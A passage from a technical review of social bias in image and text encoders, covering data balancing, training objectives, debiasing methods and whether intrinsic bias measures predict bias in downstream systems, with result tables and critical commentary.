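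That probe measures how accurately a photograph's country can be predicted from its vector, using 25 training examples per country. Pouget and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of cultural diversity. Under the independence standard from fair representation theory, a high score would be a fault, because a classifier could use the same information to treat regions differently.

They also tested the order of the data, using the English and the translated global versions.

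| Training | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8% | 70.4% |
| English, then global for the last sixth | 46.2% | 68.5% |
| English, then global for the last third | 49.2% | 68.4% |
| Global only | 49.5% | 68.2% |
| Global, then English for the last sixth | 45.9% | 70.3% |
| Both mixed throughout, in equal parts | 48.3% | 69.7% |

Following global data with a final phase of English data restored all the lost accuracy on ImageNet and kept about two points of the gain on landmarks. Pouget and colleagues argue that the reverse order does not work, because a model that starts with English data never catches up. Their figures support this only when the final phase is short. A model that started with English data but had a third of its training on global data came within the margin of error of the global model. Recognising landmarks seems to depend heavily on the data used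 last in training, as representation bias does. Mixing global and English data throughout training gave the best compromise, but it requires training a new model.

*Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) translated all the captions in a DataComp pool of 128 million image-caption pairs before filtering the pool and training CLIP, so that the filter would not reject images because of their captions' language. After a quality filter removed about 60% of the data, translated global data still beat English data by 2.2 points on Dollar Street, but the difference on GeoDE vanished.

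### From one billion to 100 billion pairs

More data might make balancing unnecessary if rare groups and places eventually appear often enough for a model to learn about them. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models on 100 billion image-text pairs and on random samples of one billion and ten billion. Random sampling keeps the mix of the data the same. Every model saw 100 billion examples in total, so models trained on the smallest dataset saw each pair about 100 times.

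Gender bias did not decrease as the dataset or the network grew. When a model had to choose between "Male" and "Female" for an ImageNet picture, it chose "Male" in 83% to 88% of cases. The associations between gender and occupations such as secretary and manager did not weaken. There was little reason to expect them to, since a larger random sample contains the same proportion of male managers.

Wang and colleagues report that more data narrowed the gaps in accuracy between groups. The table gives the gap between the best and worst groups, in percentage points, for datasets of 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs.

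| Network | Gap by income, Dollar Street | Gap by region, GeoDE |
|---|---|---|
| Small (B) | 32.5 / 29.9 / 29.0 | 4.7 / 5.5 / 4.4 |
| Medium (L) | 29.7 / 29.8 / 30.4 | 3.2 / 4.0 / 2.8 |
| Large (H) | 32.2 / 33.0 / 32.1 | 3.6 / 3.0 / 2.7 |

The claim holds for regions, but the changes are small. In the large network, increasing the data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs raised accuracy on African photographs by 0.2 points and lowered it on European ones by the same amount. For income, the trend is clear only in the small network. In the medium one, accuracy on photographs from the poorest homes fell from 35.7% to 33.7% with the same increase in data. Dropping the English-only filter had reduced the income gap by five points, a larger reduction than a hundredfold increase in data produced in any of these networks.

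The extra data helped rare content more than common content. With ten examples per country, the medium network's accuracy at guessing where a Dollar Street photograph was taken rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. Retrieval also improved more for rarer languages such as Telugu than for common ones.

Wang and colleagues also compared three sets of five billion pairs: a random English sample, English pairs that passed a CLIP filter, and pairs chosen by a classifier they trained on web data. The table gives accuracy in per cent after 30 billion training examples.

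| Test | Random English sample | CLIP filter | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7 | 76.1 | 73.6 |
| Dollar Street, poorest homes | 33.0 | 32.1 | 33.3 |
| Dollar Street, richest homes | 65.7 | 62.2 | 67.3 |
| GeoDE, Africa | 92.2 | 91.6 | 90.1 |
| GeoDE, Europe | 94.8 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

The CLIP filter reduced the income gap from 32.7 points to 30.1, but only because accuracy fell more on photographs from rich homes than on those from poor ones. The gap alone would make this look like an improvement. The trained classifier widened the gap by raising accuracy slightly for the poorest homes and more for the richest. It did the clearest harm on photographs from Africa, where errors rose by about a quarter.

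The CLIP filter also unexpectedly reduced the model's preference for one gender on ImageNet pictures, which was 14 points away from an even split, compared with 31 for the random sample. That figure varied between 11 and 27 points during training, so its exact size means little, but it was below the random sample's at every checkpoint. The filter can therefore weaken a model's default to "Male" even though it cuts the share of women in the dataset. Wang and colleagues don't investigate why.

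### Rewriting sentences for text encoders

Text can be balanced without discarding any data. In counterfactual augmentation, a program finds sentences with a gendered word and adds a second version with the gender reversed, so that "the man who pioneered the church" also appears as "the woman who pioneered the church". If 80 sentences about doctors mention a man and 20 mention a woman, the augmented corpus has 100 of each. Some of the new sentences will be false because they change the gender of a real person.

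Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, applied this to BERT and to ALBERT, a smaller relative, using English Wikipedia. In the two-sided version, they trained a model from scratch on the original and rewritten sentences together. In the one-sided version, they further trained a public model on the rewritten sentences alone.

The one-sided version changed the models more, but it sometimes reversed the associations. This is expected, because the rewritten sentences alone describe 20 male doctors and 80 female ones. The result also qualifies the CLIP finding about timing. Late training can evidently shift associations a long way if the new data are skewed the other way, but the CLIP experiment used balanced data.

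Webster and colleagues evaluated the two-sided models on the five measures in the table, and zero is the best score on each. For the first two rows, they trained each model on a language task and calculated how closely its judgements about professions followed the share of women in each profession in US labour statistics. The tasks were deciding whom a pronoun refers to and rating the similarity of sentences such as "a man is walking" and "a nurse is walking". The third row comes from predicting people's professions from their online biographies, and shows how strongly the gender gap in correct answers depends on the profession's gender balance. For the last two rows, the pretrained model is used directly to fill the blank in sentences such as "Maria studied ___ at college", and the score is the average number of answers per template that differ significantly by gender.

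| Measure | BERT, original | BERT, augmented | ALBERT, original | ALBERT, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Blanks after gendered nouns | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Blanks after first names | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.7 |

Augmentation lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, and its benefits remained after training on the pronoun and similarity tasks. But these tasks use the same kind of gendered words that the program swapped. The program did not swap first names, and the associations with names barely changed in BERT and grew slightly in ALBERT.

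To test whether the method affects words it doesn't cover, Webster and colleagues swapped only names beginning with A to M. When the replacement had a randomly chosen gender, the score for those names fell from 3.9 to 1.2, and the score for names from N to Z fell from 2.5 to 2.0. They take the second drop as a sign that the model was losing a general concept of gender, though the drop is small. Replacing names with others of the same gender also reduced the A to M score, to 2.5, so part of the effect on those names must come from mixing names up.

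The biographies are the only test made of real text, and augmentation did not help there. Webster and colleagues warn that the dataset contains wrong labels. They add that the task differs from the others, because a model may need to know that people describe men and women differently in order to recognise both equally well. Still, for a company that screens CVs, this test is closer to actual use than the tests built from invented sentences.

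More dropout, a setting that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, also weakened these associations without rewriting the data. Webster and colleagues trained the public BERT model for another 100,000 steps on ordinary Wikipedia text with more dropout. The score for first names fell from 3.4 to 0.7 and the pronoun correlation from 0.37 to 0.10, both lower than with augmentation, but accuracy on the pronoun task dropped from 93% to 88%.

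## Experiments on the training objective

Comparing iGPT with SimCLRv2 can't isolate the effect of the training objective, because the models also differ in network and input size. A better experiment would keep the images and the network fixed and change only the objective.

### Eleven objectives on one network

Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022) came closest to an experiment on the training objective in *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning*. They compared 11 public self-supervised encoders, all ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. They ran 39 association tests from the iEAT collection on each encoder and counted an association as a bias if its p-value fell below a threshold.

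The encoders belong to three families. Geometric objectives train the network on a spatial task, such as predicting whether a picture has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Clustering objectives train it to predict which group of similar images a picture belongs to. The contrastive family includes SimCLR, two versions of MoCo, and an older method, NPID. Sirotkin and colleagues also put BYOL in this family, although it only pulls the representations of two views of an image together and never pushes those of other images away.

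At a threshold of 0.01, the contrastive encoders each had between 8 and 12 biases, while ODC, a clustering method, had two and rotation prediction had none. But a non-contrastive encoder that predicts the relative location of two patches had one of the highest counts.

With 39 tests per encoder, chance would produce about 0.4 significant results at this threshold. If the tests were independent, chance would produce two or more about 6% of the time, and eight or more very rarely. ODC's two significant results are therefore weak evidence of any bias. But the tests share pictures, so one unusual set of photographs could produce several significant results at once.

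A bigger problem for the counts is that ResNet-50 with random weights also showed many significant associations, which it can't have learned from anything. Sirotkin and colleagues retested 13 of them after shuffling the pixels in the pictures of the two groups, which destroys everything except the distribution of pixel values. Eleven remained. The pleasant pictures are brighter than the unpleasant ones, and photographs of light-skinned people are brighter than those of dark-skinned people, so a network can link them by brightness without recognising what they show. This is less likely to explain the high count for SimCLR, whose training randomly recolours the images.

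To compare the families, Sirotkin and colleagues randomly reassigned five contrastive and five other encoders to two groups and checked how often the difference in counts exceeded the real one. The p-value, averaged over many thresholds, was 0.045, but an average of p-values can be too low by up to a factor of two. They also tested the pattern on the same ten encoders in which they had first noticed it.

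Better features might also explain the difference, since an encoder that recognises more of what a picture shows has more to associate. The five contrastive encoders averaged 65% accuracy on ImageNet and the five others 53%. Three encoders with similar accuracy allow a fairer comparison:

| Encoder | Family | ImageNet accuracy | Passes over the data | Biases at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Geometric | 55.0% | 70 | 0 |
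| NPID | Contrastive | 56.6% | 200 | At least 8 |
| ODC | Clustering | 57.7% | 440 | 2 |

Accuracy alone therefore can't explain the counts, and neither can training length, since ODC trained the longest, although batch size and learning rate also varied. Sirotkin and colleagues suggest that a contrastive loss gives similar vectors to any two pictures that look alike, even if one shows a group and the other an unrelated concept. They suggest that predicting a rotation does this less. This is plausible for rotation but doesn't explain the relative-location encoder's high count.

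The families also differ mainly in their deeper layers. In an early part of the network, five associations were significant at the 0.01 level, and four of them, all concerning race, appeared in every encoder. The choice of objective may therefore matter less to a user who takes vectors from an intermediate layer.

### Opposite associations from the same images

*A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt, 2023) reported both the number of significant results and their direction, which a count alone does not show, for six vision transformers. Three models, DINO, MoCo and MSN, learned by comparing views of an image. The other three learned by predicting missing content, which was hidden patches for BEiT and MAE and the next pixel for iGPT. In the table, a positive effect size means that the first target group lies closer to the first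 attribute.

| Groups and attributes | DINO | MoCo | MSN | BEiT | iGPT | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women, career or family | 0.38 | 1.41 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Thin and fat people, pleasant or unpleasant | 1.24 | 0.64 | 1.64 | 1.72 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Light and dark skin, pleasant or unpleasant | −0.13 | −0.11 | −1.09 | 1.14 | 1.31 | 0.96 |
| European and Native Americans, pleasant or unpleasant | 0.84 | −0.66 | 0.60 | 0.28 | −1.32 | −1.15 |
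| Flowers and insects, pleasant or unpleasant | −0.12 | 1.68 | 0.10 | −1.02 | −0.55 | −1.15 |

DINO places European Americans closer than Native Americans to pleasant pictures, and MAE does the reverse, although the paper lists both as trained on the same dataset. The images therefore don't determine the direction of an association by themselves. (The paper's own example of a reversal, between MAE and MoCo, doesn't match its table, where both have negative scores on this test. MoCo also learned from a smaller version of ImageNet.)

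All six encoders associate men with careers and thin people with pleasantness. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute such shared associations to the training data, but the test pictures could also be responsible. Every encoder was tested on the same pictures, and the paper connects some of the weight and skin-tone associations to brightness. Brightness may also explain why only the three generative models associate light skin with pleasantness, since a model that reconstructs or predicts pixels has to encode brightness. The same three models place pleasant pictures closer to insects than to flowers, which casts doubt on whether the test measures pleasantness in them.

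Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that generative objectives lead to more bias than objectives that compare views. The average absolute effect size over their 15 tests was between 0.61 and 0.64 for the models trained to compare views and between 0.68 and 0.78 for the generative models. The ranges don't overlap, but with three models in each group, a permutation test couldn't give a p-value below 0.05. The result doesn't contradict the one for ResNet-50, because none of the objectives tested there involved filling in pixels.

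The same change to the data can also have different effects under different objectives. Brinkmann and colleagues made 159,393 counterfactual images from ImageNet. A program captioned each picture, swapped words such as "man" and "woman" in the caption, and repainted the person to match, leaving the background unchanged. The team then either gave a pretrained encoder one more pass of training on the new images alone or trained an encoder from scratch on the old and new images together. The table shows the effect size for men, women, careers and family, and accuracy on CIFAR-10.

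| Encoder and training | Effect size | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BEiT, one more pass | 0.65 → 0.45 | 87.5% → 84.8% |
| MoCo, one more pass | 1.41 → 1.39 | 95.1%, unchanged |
| MAE, one more pass | 0.59 → 0.64 | 89.6%, unchanged |
| MoCo, from scratch | 1.25 → 1.04 | 90.4% → 90.9% |
| MAE, from scratch | 0.50 → 0.55 | 82.9% → 71.2% |

Both times, the association weakened in BEiT and MoCo and grew slightly in MAE. The differences are small and appear to come from single runs. Before any counterfactual images were used, MoCo's score was 1.41 for the public encoder and 1.25 for the one Brinkmann and colleagues trained themselves. That difference is almost as large as the drop from 1.25 to 1.04.

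### How small groups merge with larger ones

A contrastive loss may do a different kind of damage to groups that are rare in the data. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of Representation and Allocation Harms in Contrastive Learning*, tested this on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes of animals and vehicles. They trained SimCLR encoders on the full dataset and on versions with only 1% of the images of one class, and repeated each experiment ten times. For classes $l$ and $m$, they then calculated the ratio

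$$\frac{D(l, m; f_l)}{D(l, m; f_{\mathrm{bal}})}$$

where $D$ is the average cosine distance between images of the two classes, $f_l$ is the encoder that saw few examples of $l$, and $f_{\mathrm{bal}}$ is the one trained on balanced data. A ratio below 1 means that the rare class has moved towards the other.

The ratio for automobiles and trucks was 0.78 when the training data contained few automobiles and 0.83 when it contained few trucks. Representations of deer moved towards those of horses (0.85), and representations of aeroplanes moved towards those of ships (0.89). Images of aeroplanes and ships often share a blue background. The results were similar with SimSiam, another method that learns from pairs of views.

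Maity and colleagues explain the merging with a model in which the images form a network of links. A share $\pi_k$ of the images belongs to group $k$, and an image from group $k$ is linked to one from group $l$ with probability $\alpha_{kl}$. A link means that the two could pass for views of the same or similar images. They also assume that the encoder can place every image anywhere on a sphere, which separates the effect of the loss from that of the network. As the number of images grows, all the images in a group end up at a single point $h_k$, and these points minimise

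$$-\sum_k \pi_k \frac{\sum_l \pi_l \alpha_{kl}\, h_k^\top h_l/\tau}{\sum_l \pi_l \alpha_{kl}} + \sum_k \pi_k \log \sum_l \pi_l\, e^{h_k^\top h_l/\tau}$$

The first part of the loss pulls linked groups together, and the second pushes all groups apart. Suppose an image of an automobile is linked to half of the other automobiles and a tenth of the trucks. With 1,000 of each, it has about 500 links to automobiles and 100 to trucks, so trucks account for 17% of the pull on it. With only ten automobiles and the same number of trucks, it has about five links to automobiles and 100 to trucks, so trucks account for 95%. The loss also does little to push trucks away from automobiles, because so few of the other images are automobiles.

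In a simulation with three groups, two of them linked, the cosine similarity between the linked groups rose from 0.52 to 0.83 as the smaller one shrank from 64 members to four. In the theoretical solution, the linked groups merge completely when the smaller one makes up less than about 1.6% of the data and the links are common enough. With fewer links, they stay apart however rare the smaller group is. SimCLR always pairs views of the same image, so the links between different images only approximate how similar their crops look.

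Maity and colleagues tested whether merging causes errors by training a linear classifier on each encoder and separating the effect of the encoder's data from the effect of the classifier's data.

| Encoder's data | Classifier's data | Rise in the share of automobiles labelled "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Balanced | None (the baseline) |
| Few automobiles | Balanced | 6.2 points |
| Few automobiles | Few automobiles | 79.8 points |

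Only about 8% of the rise comes from the encoder. The rest comes from the classifier, which in the last row learned from only seven or eight pictures of automobiles. A user with balanced labels would avoid most of these errors, but not all. Even with a balanced classifier, the scarcity of a class in the encoder's data lowered accuracy on that class by at least 7.9 points for the six classes in the main analysis, and by 15.5 points for deer. A method that gives more weight to rare examples without needing group labels reduced the drop for automobiles to 5.3 points.

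CIFAR-10 contains no labelled groups of people, so Maity and colleagues also studied 400,000 online biographies, using BERT after contrastive training on them. Female surgeons, who are 15% of the surgeons, were slightly closer to female dentists than to male surgeons (a ratio of 0.95). Female attorneys were closer to female paralegals than to male attorneys (0.94). These results fit the theory but are much weaker evidence for it than the CIFAR-10 experiment, because there was no encoder trained on balanced biographies for comparison, and the texts contain pronouns, which would bring women's biographies together even if half the surgeons were women.

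### Contrast within a group

Some researchers change the loss so that group information no longer helps to reduce it. In an ordinary contrastive batch, an encoder can use long hair to match two views of a woman if most of the other faces are men's. Tsai, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Contrastive Learning*, remove this advantage by drawing every example in a batch from the same group. In the simpler of their two versions, the loss is

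$$L = -\mathbb{E}_a\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z'_i)/\tau)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z'_j)/\tau)}\right]$$

where $z_i$ and $z'_i$ are the vectors for two views of example $i$, and all $n$ examples belong to group $a$. If everyone in the batch is a woman, gender can't distinguish the right match from the wrong ones. *Conditional Contrastive Learning with Kernel* (2022) describes this as the reason the model will ignore the attribute.

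That seems too strong, because the new loss no longer rewards group information but doesn't penalise it either. Features such as hair length still help to tell one woman from another, and they also reveal gender. When Tsai and colleagues drew each comparison in a speech experiment from a single speaker, a classifier could still identify the speaker from the encoder's output 71% of the time, down from 93% with ordinary training. With 251 speakers, random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time.

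The fairness results come from tables of personal data, not images. On the Adult dataset, the parity gap between men and women fell from 0.23 to 0.06, and the AUROC for predicting income rose from 0.62 to 0.69. Both results come from training that also limited how much the vectors reveal about gender, so the change in sampling was not the only protection. Two earlier methods with the same limit had only slightly larger gaps, 0.07 and 0.08. All these encoders predict income poorly compared with the marginally invariant models that Parikh and colleagues trained on a more skewed version of Adult, which had an AUROC of 0.79.

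The method requires a group label for every training example, which nobody has for a billion web images. *FairContrast* (2025) also requires task labels, which it uses to pull together the representations of people from different groups who have the same favourable outcome.

### An adversary with few group labels

An adversary of the kind LAFTR uses can work with far fewer labels. Qi, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Optimization for Adversarial Fair Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, leave the contrastive loss unchanged and add a term for the adversary:

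$$\min_w \max_{w'}\; L_{\mathrm{contrastive}}(w) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log D_{w'}(a \mid E_w(x))\right]$$

Here $w$ and $w'$ are the weights of the encoder and the adversary, $E_w(x)$ is the vector for image $x$, and $D_{w'}$ is the probability the adversary assigns to the correct group $a$. A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on hiding the group. Only the second term needs group labels, and on CelebA, Qi and colleagues used them for 5% of the training images, or about 8,000.

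They then froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier to predict whether annotators had called a face attractive. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the gaps between men and women in percentage points.

| Encoder training | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 80.1 | 26.6 | 45.0 |
| SogCLR, a SimCLR variant with a similar loss to theirs | 80.5 | 25.4 | 44.5 |
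| SimCLR with some same-group batches | 79.9 | 22.2 | 39.6 |
| Contrastive loss with an adversary | 80.0 | 14.9 | 36.5 |

The adversary reduced the odds gap by about two fifths relative to SogCLR, with almost no loss of accuracy. It also did better than same-group sampling, although that method could use only the labelled 5% here and might improve with more labels. The advantage over SogCLR also held when Qi and colleagues trained encoders on CelebA and used them to predict gender on UTKFace, where the odds gap between age groups was 4.5 points with the adversary and 6.3 with SogCLR.

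The vectors still contained information about gender. A parity gap of 36.5 points implies, by Madras and colleagues' bound, that the best possible adversary could predict gender from them with an average accuracy of at least 68%.

### A filter on a finished text encoder

Both methods require training the encoder again. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *FairFil*, instead leave BERT as it is and train a single extra layer, the filter, to rewrite its output. For a sentence such as "he is good at playing his basketball", a program makes a second version with "she" and "her". If $d$ and $d'$ are the filtered vectors of the two sentences and $w$ is the vector of a gendered word in the first, the loss is

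$$L = -I_{\mathrm{NCE}}(d, d') + \beta\, I_{\mathrm{CLUB}}(d, w)$$

The first term works like SimCLR's loss, with the swapped sentence as the second view, so the filter learns to keep what the two versions share. The second term estimates how much information $d$ contains about the gendered word, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The method needs lists of paired words but no labels for people. Cheng and colleagues trained the filter on about 183,000 sentences.

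The average absolute effect size over six sentence association tests fell from 0.354 to 0.150. Without the second term it fell to 0.179, so most of the reduction came from the paired sentences. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT with the filter held fixed. When the task was to judge whether film reviews are positive, the filter lowered the average effect size from 0.291 to 0.182 and accuracy from 92.7% to 91.6%.

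That whole improvement came from one test. In the fine-tuned BERT without a filter, the association of men's and women's names with mathematics or the arts had an effect size of 1.153, and the filter reduced it to 0.099. The average effect size on the other five tests rose from 0.118 to 0.198. For example, fine-tuning alone nearly eliminated the association between gendered words and careers (0.010), but with the filter it was 0.377.

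### Bias that remains recoverable

An edit can succeed on an association test without removing much information. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, studied two methods for word vectors. The first, from Bolukbasi and colleagues, finds a direction $g$ of length 1 that separates words such as "he" and "she", and subtracts each neutral word's component along it:

$$v \leftarrow v - (v^\top g)\,g$$

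Afterwards, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he". The second method, from Zhao and colleagues, trains new vectors that store gender in the last coordinate, which users can delete.

Gonen and Goldberg took words that had leaned strongly towards one gender before the edit. They sorted the 1,000 strongest into two clusters without using gender labels, then checked how often the clusters matched the original lean. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others.

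| Method | Clustering accuracy, ordinary vectors → edited | Classifier accuracy, ordinary vectors → edited |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a direction | 99.9% → 92.5% | 98.3% → 88.9% |
| Storing gender in one coordinate | 100% → 85.6% | 98.7% → 96.5% |

The edits changed each word's position relative to "he" and "she" but left most distances between neutral words nearly the same. "Nurse" was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", so its neighbours revealed the stereotype. A program that screens CVs could learn to rank one cluster of words above the other without using a gendered word.

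Some of the remaining gender association reflects what the words mean. The words that leaned most towards women include "breastfeeding", and those that leaned most towards men include "training camp". Any useful set of vectors would keep such topics apart, so removing the association completely would damage the vectors. But the result also held for occupations. After the first edit, an occupation's number of male-leaning neighbours still correlated with its original bias at 0.61, down from 0.75. Cheng and colleagues' association tests and accuracy figures would not detect information that remains in this form.

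### Gender and age in CLIP's attention heads

A more targeted edit requires knowing which part of the network carries the bias. In a vision transformer, each layer contains several attention heads, which gather information from different patches of the image. CLIP's final image vector is the sum of contributions from these heads and other parts of the network, so researchers can compare each head's contribution with the vector for a word. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for the 384 heads of an L/14 model trained on LAION-2B, using 25,416 FACET photographs of people in 42 occupations.

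They looked for heads whose average contribution for an occupation matched one demographic description, such as "woman", clearly more than others. To test a head, they replaced its contribution for each image with its average over all images. This removes the head's information about individual images and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

Among people with the same actual occupation, editing four heads reduced the association between gender and predicted occupation from 0.381 to 0.362 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 64.7%. Editing four random heads from the same layers left the association at 0.381 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002. Yasser and colleagues chose their selection thresholds by trying 2,400 combinations on the photographs used for this comparison, which favours the selected heads over the random ones. That probably doesn't fully explain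 a drop of more than nine standard deviations, but they didn't confirm the result on new photographs.

The overall change is small because it averages over many occupations. For doctors it was much larger:

| Predicted occupation | Female doctors, before → after | Male doctors, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 13.4% → 29.6% | 37.2% → 38.3% |
| Nurse | 78.2% → 55.3% | 39.4% → 36.7% |

A single head in the last layer accounted for most of this change. The edit also lowered accuracy on actual nurses by 5.4 points, because the model had been recognising some of them by their gender. Yasser and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to find bias, not to remove it.

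The same procedure found three heads for age, but editing them reduced the overall association only from 0.224 to 0.222. The model recognised 89% of young guards and 45% of older ones, and the edit did not change the figure for older guards, though the test included only 29 of them. Age may be spread over more of the network than gender is, or descriptions such as "older person" may be a poor way to find the heads that encode it.

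## Correlations between encoder bias and downstream bias

A developer who chooses the encoder with the lowest score on an association test needs to know whether the finished system will be less biased too. The usual way to find out is to measure the intrinsic bias of several encoders, build the same kind of system on each one, measure the bias of those systems, and correlate the two sets of scores. If encoder $i$ has intrinsic bias $b_i$ and its system has downstream bias $d_i$, Pearson's correlation is

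$$r = \frac{\sum_i (b_i - \bar{b})(d_i - \bar{d})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar{b})^2 \sum_i (d_i - \bar{d})^2}}$$

where $\bar{b}$ and $\bar{d}$ are the averages. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks.

The correlation formula subtracts the averages and rescales the differences, so it doesn't measure how much bias there is or how much changing the encoder would reduce it. Suppose three encoders have bias scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If the systems built on them score 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32, the correlation is 1, but replacing the most biased encoder with the least biased lowers downstream bias by only 0.02. If the systems score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.50, the correlation is 0, although all three are heavily biased.

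### Word vectors and language models

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT predicts bias in two kinds of text system. They made many sets of word vectors with different amounts of bias. For some, they changed the training text by removing sentences that fit a stereotype or sentences that contradicted one. For others, they edited the finished vectors, for example by moving "she" and "housekeeper" further apart or closer together.

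They then froze each set of vectors and trained a system on it. One kind of system worked out whom a pronoun refers to, and they tested it on WinoBias, a set of sentences in which the correct answer either matches or contradicts a stereotype about an occupation. The other detected hate speech on Twitter, and they compared its performance on tweets aimed at different groups.

The clearest positive correlation was for pronouns with word2vec, a common method for learning word vectors. The correlation was not significant on the same task with fastText, which builds each word's vector partly from fragments of the word. For hate speech in English, the combined data showed no relationship, but the correlation for recall (the share of hateful tweets that a system catches) was moderately positive among the edited vectors and moderately negative among those from altered training text. The Spanish results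 had no overall trend.

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared intrinsic and downstream measures of bias in 19 released language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. They fine-tuned the models to detect toxic text and also had most of them complete sentences about people from different groups. For each measure, they calculated a model's bias as the variance of its scores across groups. The main comparison paired two intrinsic measures with four downstream ones for each of gender, race and religion. The 24 resulting correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and 13 were negative.

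*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) fine-tuned five language models to predict occupations from biographies. Only some intrinsic bias measures correlated strongly with bias in the fine-tuned models. With only five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

### Mismatched and noisy measures

Some of these weak results come from comparing measures of different biases. One of the WEAT tests that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used measures whether male words are closer to mathematics words and female words to arts words, while WinoBias is about occupations. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from each task's data. It found moderate to high correlations with some downstream measures and little or none with others.

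Cao and colleagues ran a similar check, replacing the pleasant and unpleasant words in their intrinsic test with words typical of non-toxic and toxic comments. For gender, the correlation with toxicity in the models' sentence completions rose from 0.21 to 0.91. That figure covers at most 12 models, because the other seven were unsuitable for generating text. The same change left the corresponding correlation for race at 0.41, so matching the measures can greatly increase the correlation but doesn't reliably produce agreement.

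Noise also weakens correlations. If $\rho_b$ and $\rho_d$ are the shares of the variation in the two scores that reflect real differences between models, and the errors are independent, then

$$r_{\mathrm{observed}} = r_{\mathrm{true}} \sqrt{\rho_b\, \rho_d}$$

If half of the variation in both the intrinsic and downstream scores is noise, a true correlation of 0.8 between them will appear as 0.4. Downstream scores can be very noisy. When Cao and colleagues raised GPT-2's temperature, which makes its output more random, the share of completions that a classifier rated as negative rose from 4.6% to 15.6%. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) found that ten tests of bias in models' outputs rank the same ten models differently, so an intrinsic measure can't agree with all of them.

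Matching the measures too closely creates the opposite problem, because the correlation between them may depend on shared data. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with downstream bias when researchers calculated both on the same dataset. When the intrinsic measure was calculated on WinoBias instead, $r^2$ was 0.025, practically no relationship. Other intrinsic measures may do better. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) reports that its measure of changes in a language model's representations correlates with behaviour for most of the models and benchmarks it covers.

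Even perfect measurements of association bias and accuracy gaps might not agree, because association bias concerns how a model represents a group, while an accuracy gap often concerns how well a system works for that group's members. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary country where northerners use "eastern" as an insult, easterners use "western", westerners use "southern" and southerners use "northern". A program that detects negative comments learns that all four words are negative.

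If a developer removes the association between "northern" and negativity, the program will miss some negative comments by southerners, who use the word as an insult. It will work no better for northerners, who never use it. Removing an association with one group therefore creates an accuracy gap that harms another. This example is artificial, but a real toxicity filter could also treat comments about women fairly and still misread comments written by women.

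### Bias in zero-shot retrieval

The correlations are much higher when the model is used without further training. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) tested three models (OpenAI's CLIP B/32 and L/14, and BLIP-2) and studied six groups: Asian, Black and White men and women.

In one experiment, they used 1,000 faces from each group, which were computer-generated blends of photographs from the Chicago Face Database. For each face $x$, they calculated a version of WEAT's effect size for a single item:

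$$s(x) = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(x, a) - \mathrm{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(x, b)}{\mathrm{std}_{t \in A \cup B} \cos(x, t)}$$

$A$ contains sentences with the 25 most pleasant words in a list of about 20,000, such as "This is the word happy", and $B$ contains sentences with the 25 most unpleasant. The model retrieved the 500 sentences closest to the face, and the researchers averaged human ratings of how pleasant the retrieved words are. They then calculated Spearman's correlation between the two scores across the 1,000 faces. In three further experiments, they changed the query and the items retrieved.

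| Query | Retrieved items | Downstream measure | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Words | Average pleasantness | 0.81 |
| Phrase naming a group | Everyday pictures | Average pleasantness | 0.78 |
| Everyday picture | Phrases naming groups | Share that name a particular group | 0.91 |
| Word | Faces | Share from a particular group | 0.78 |

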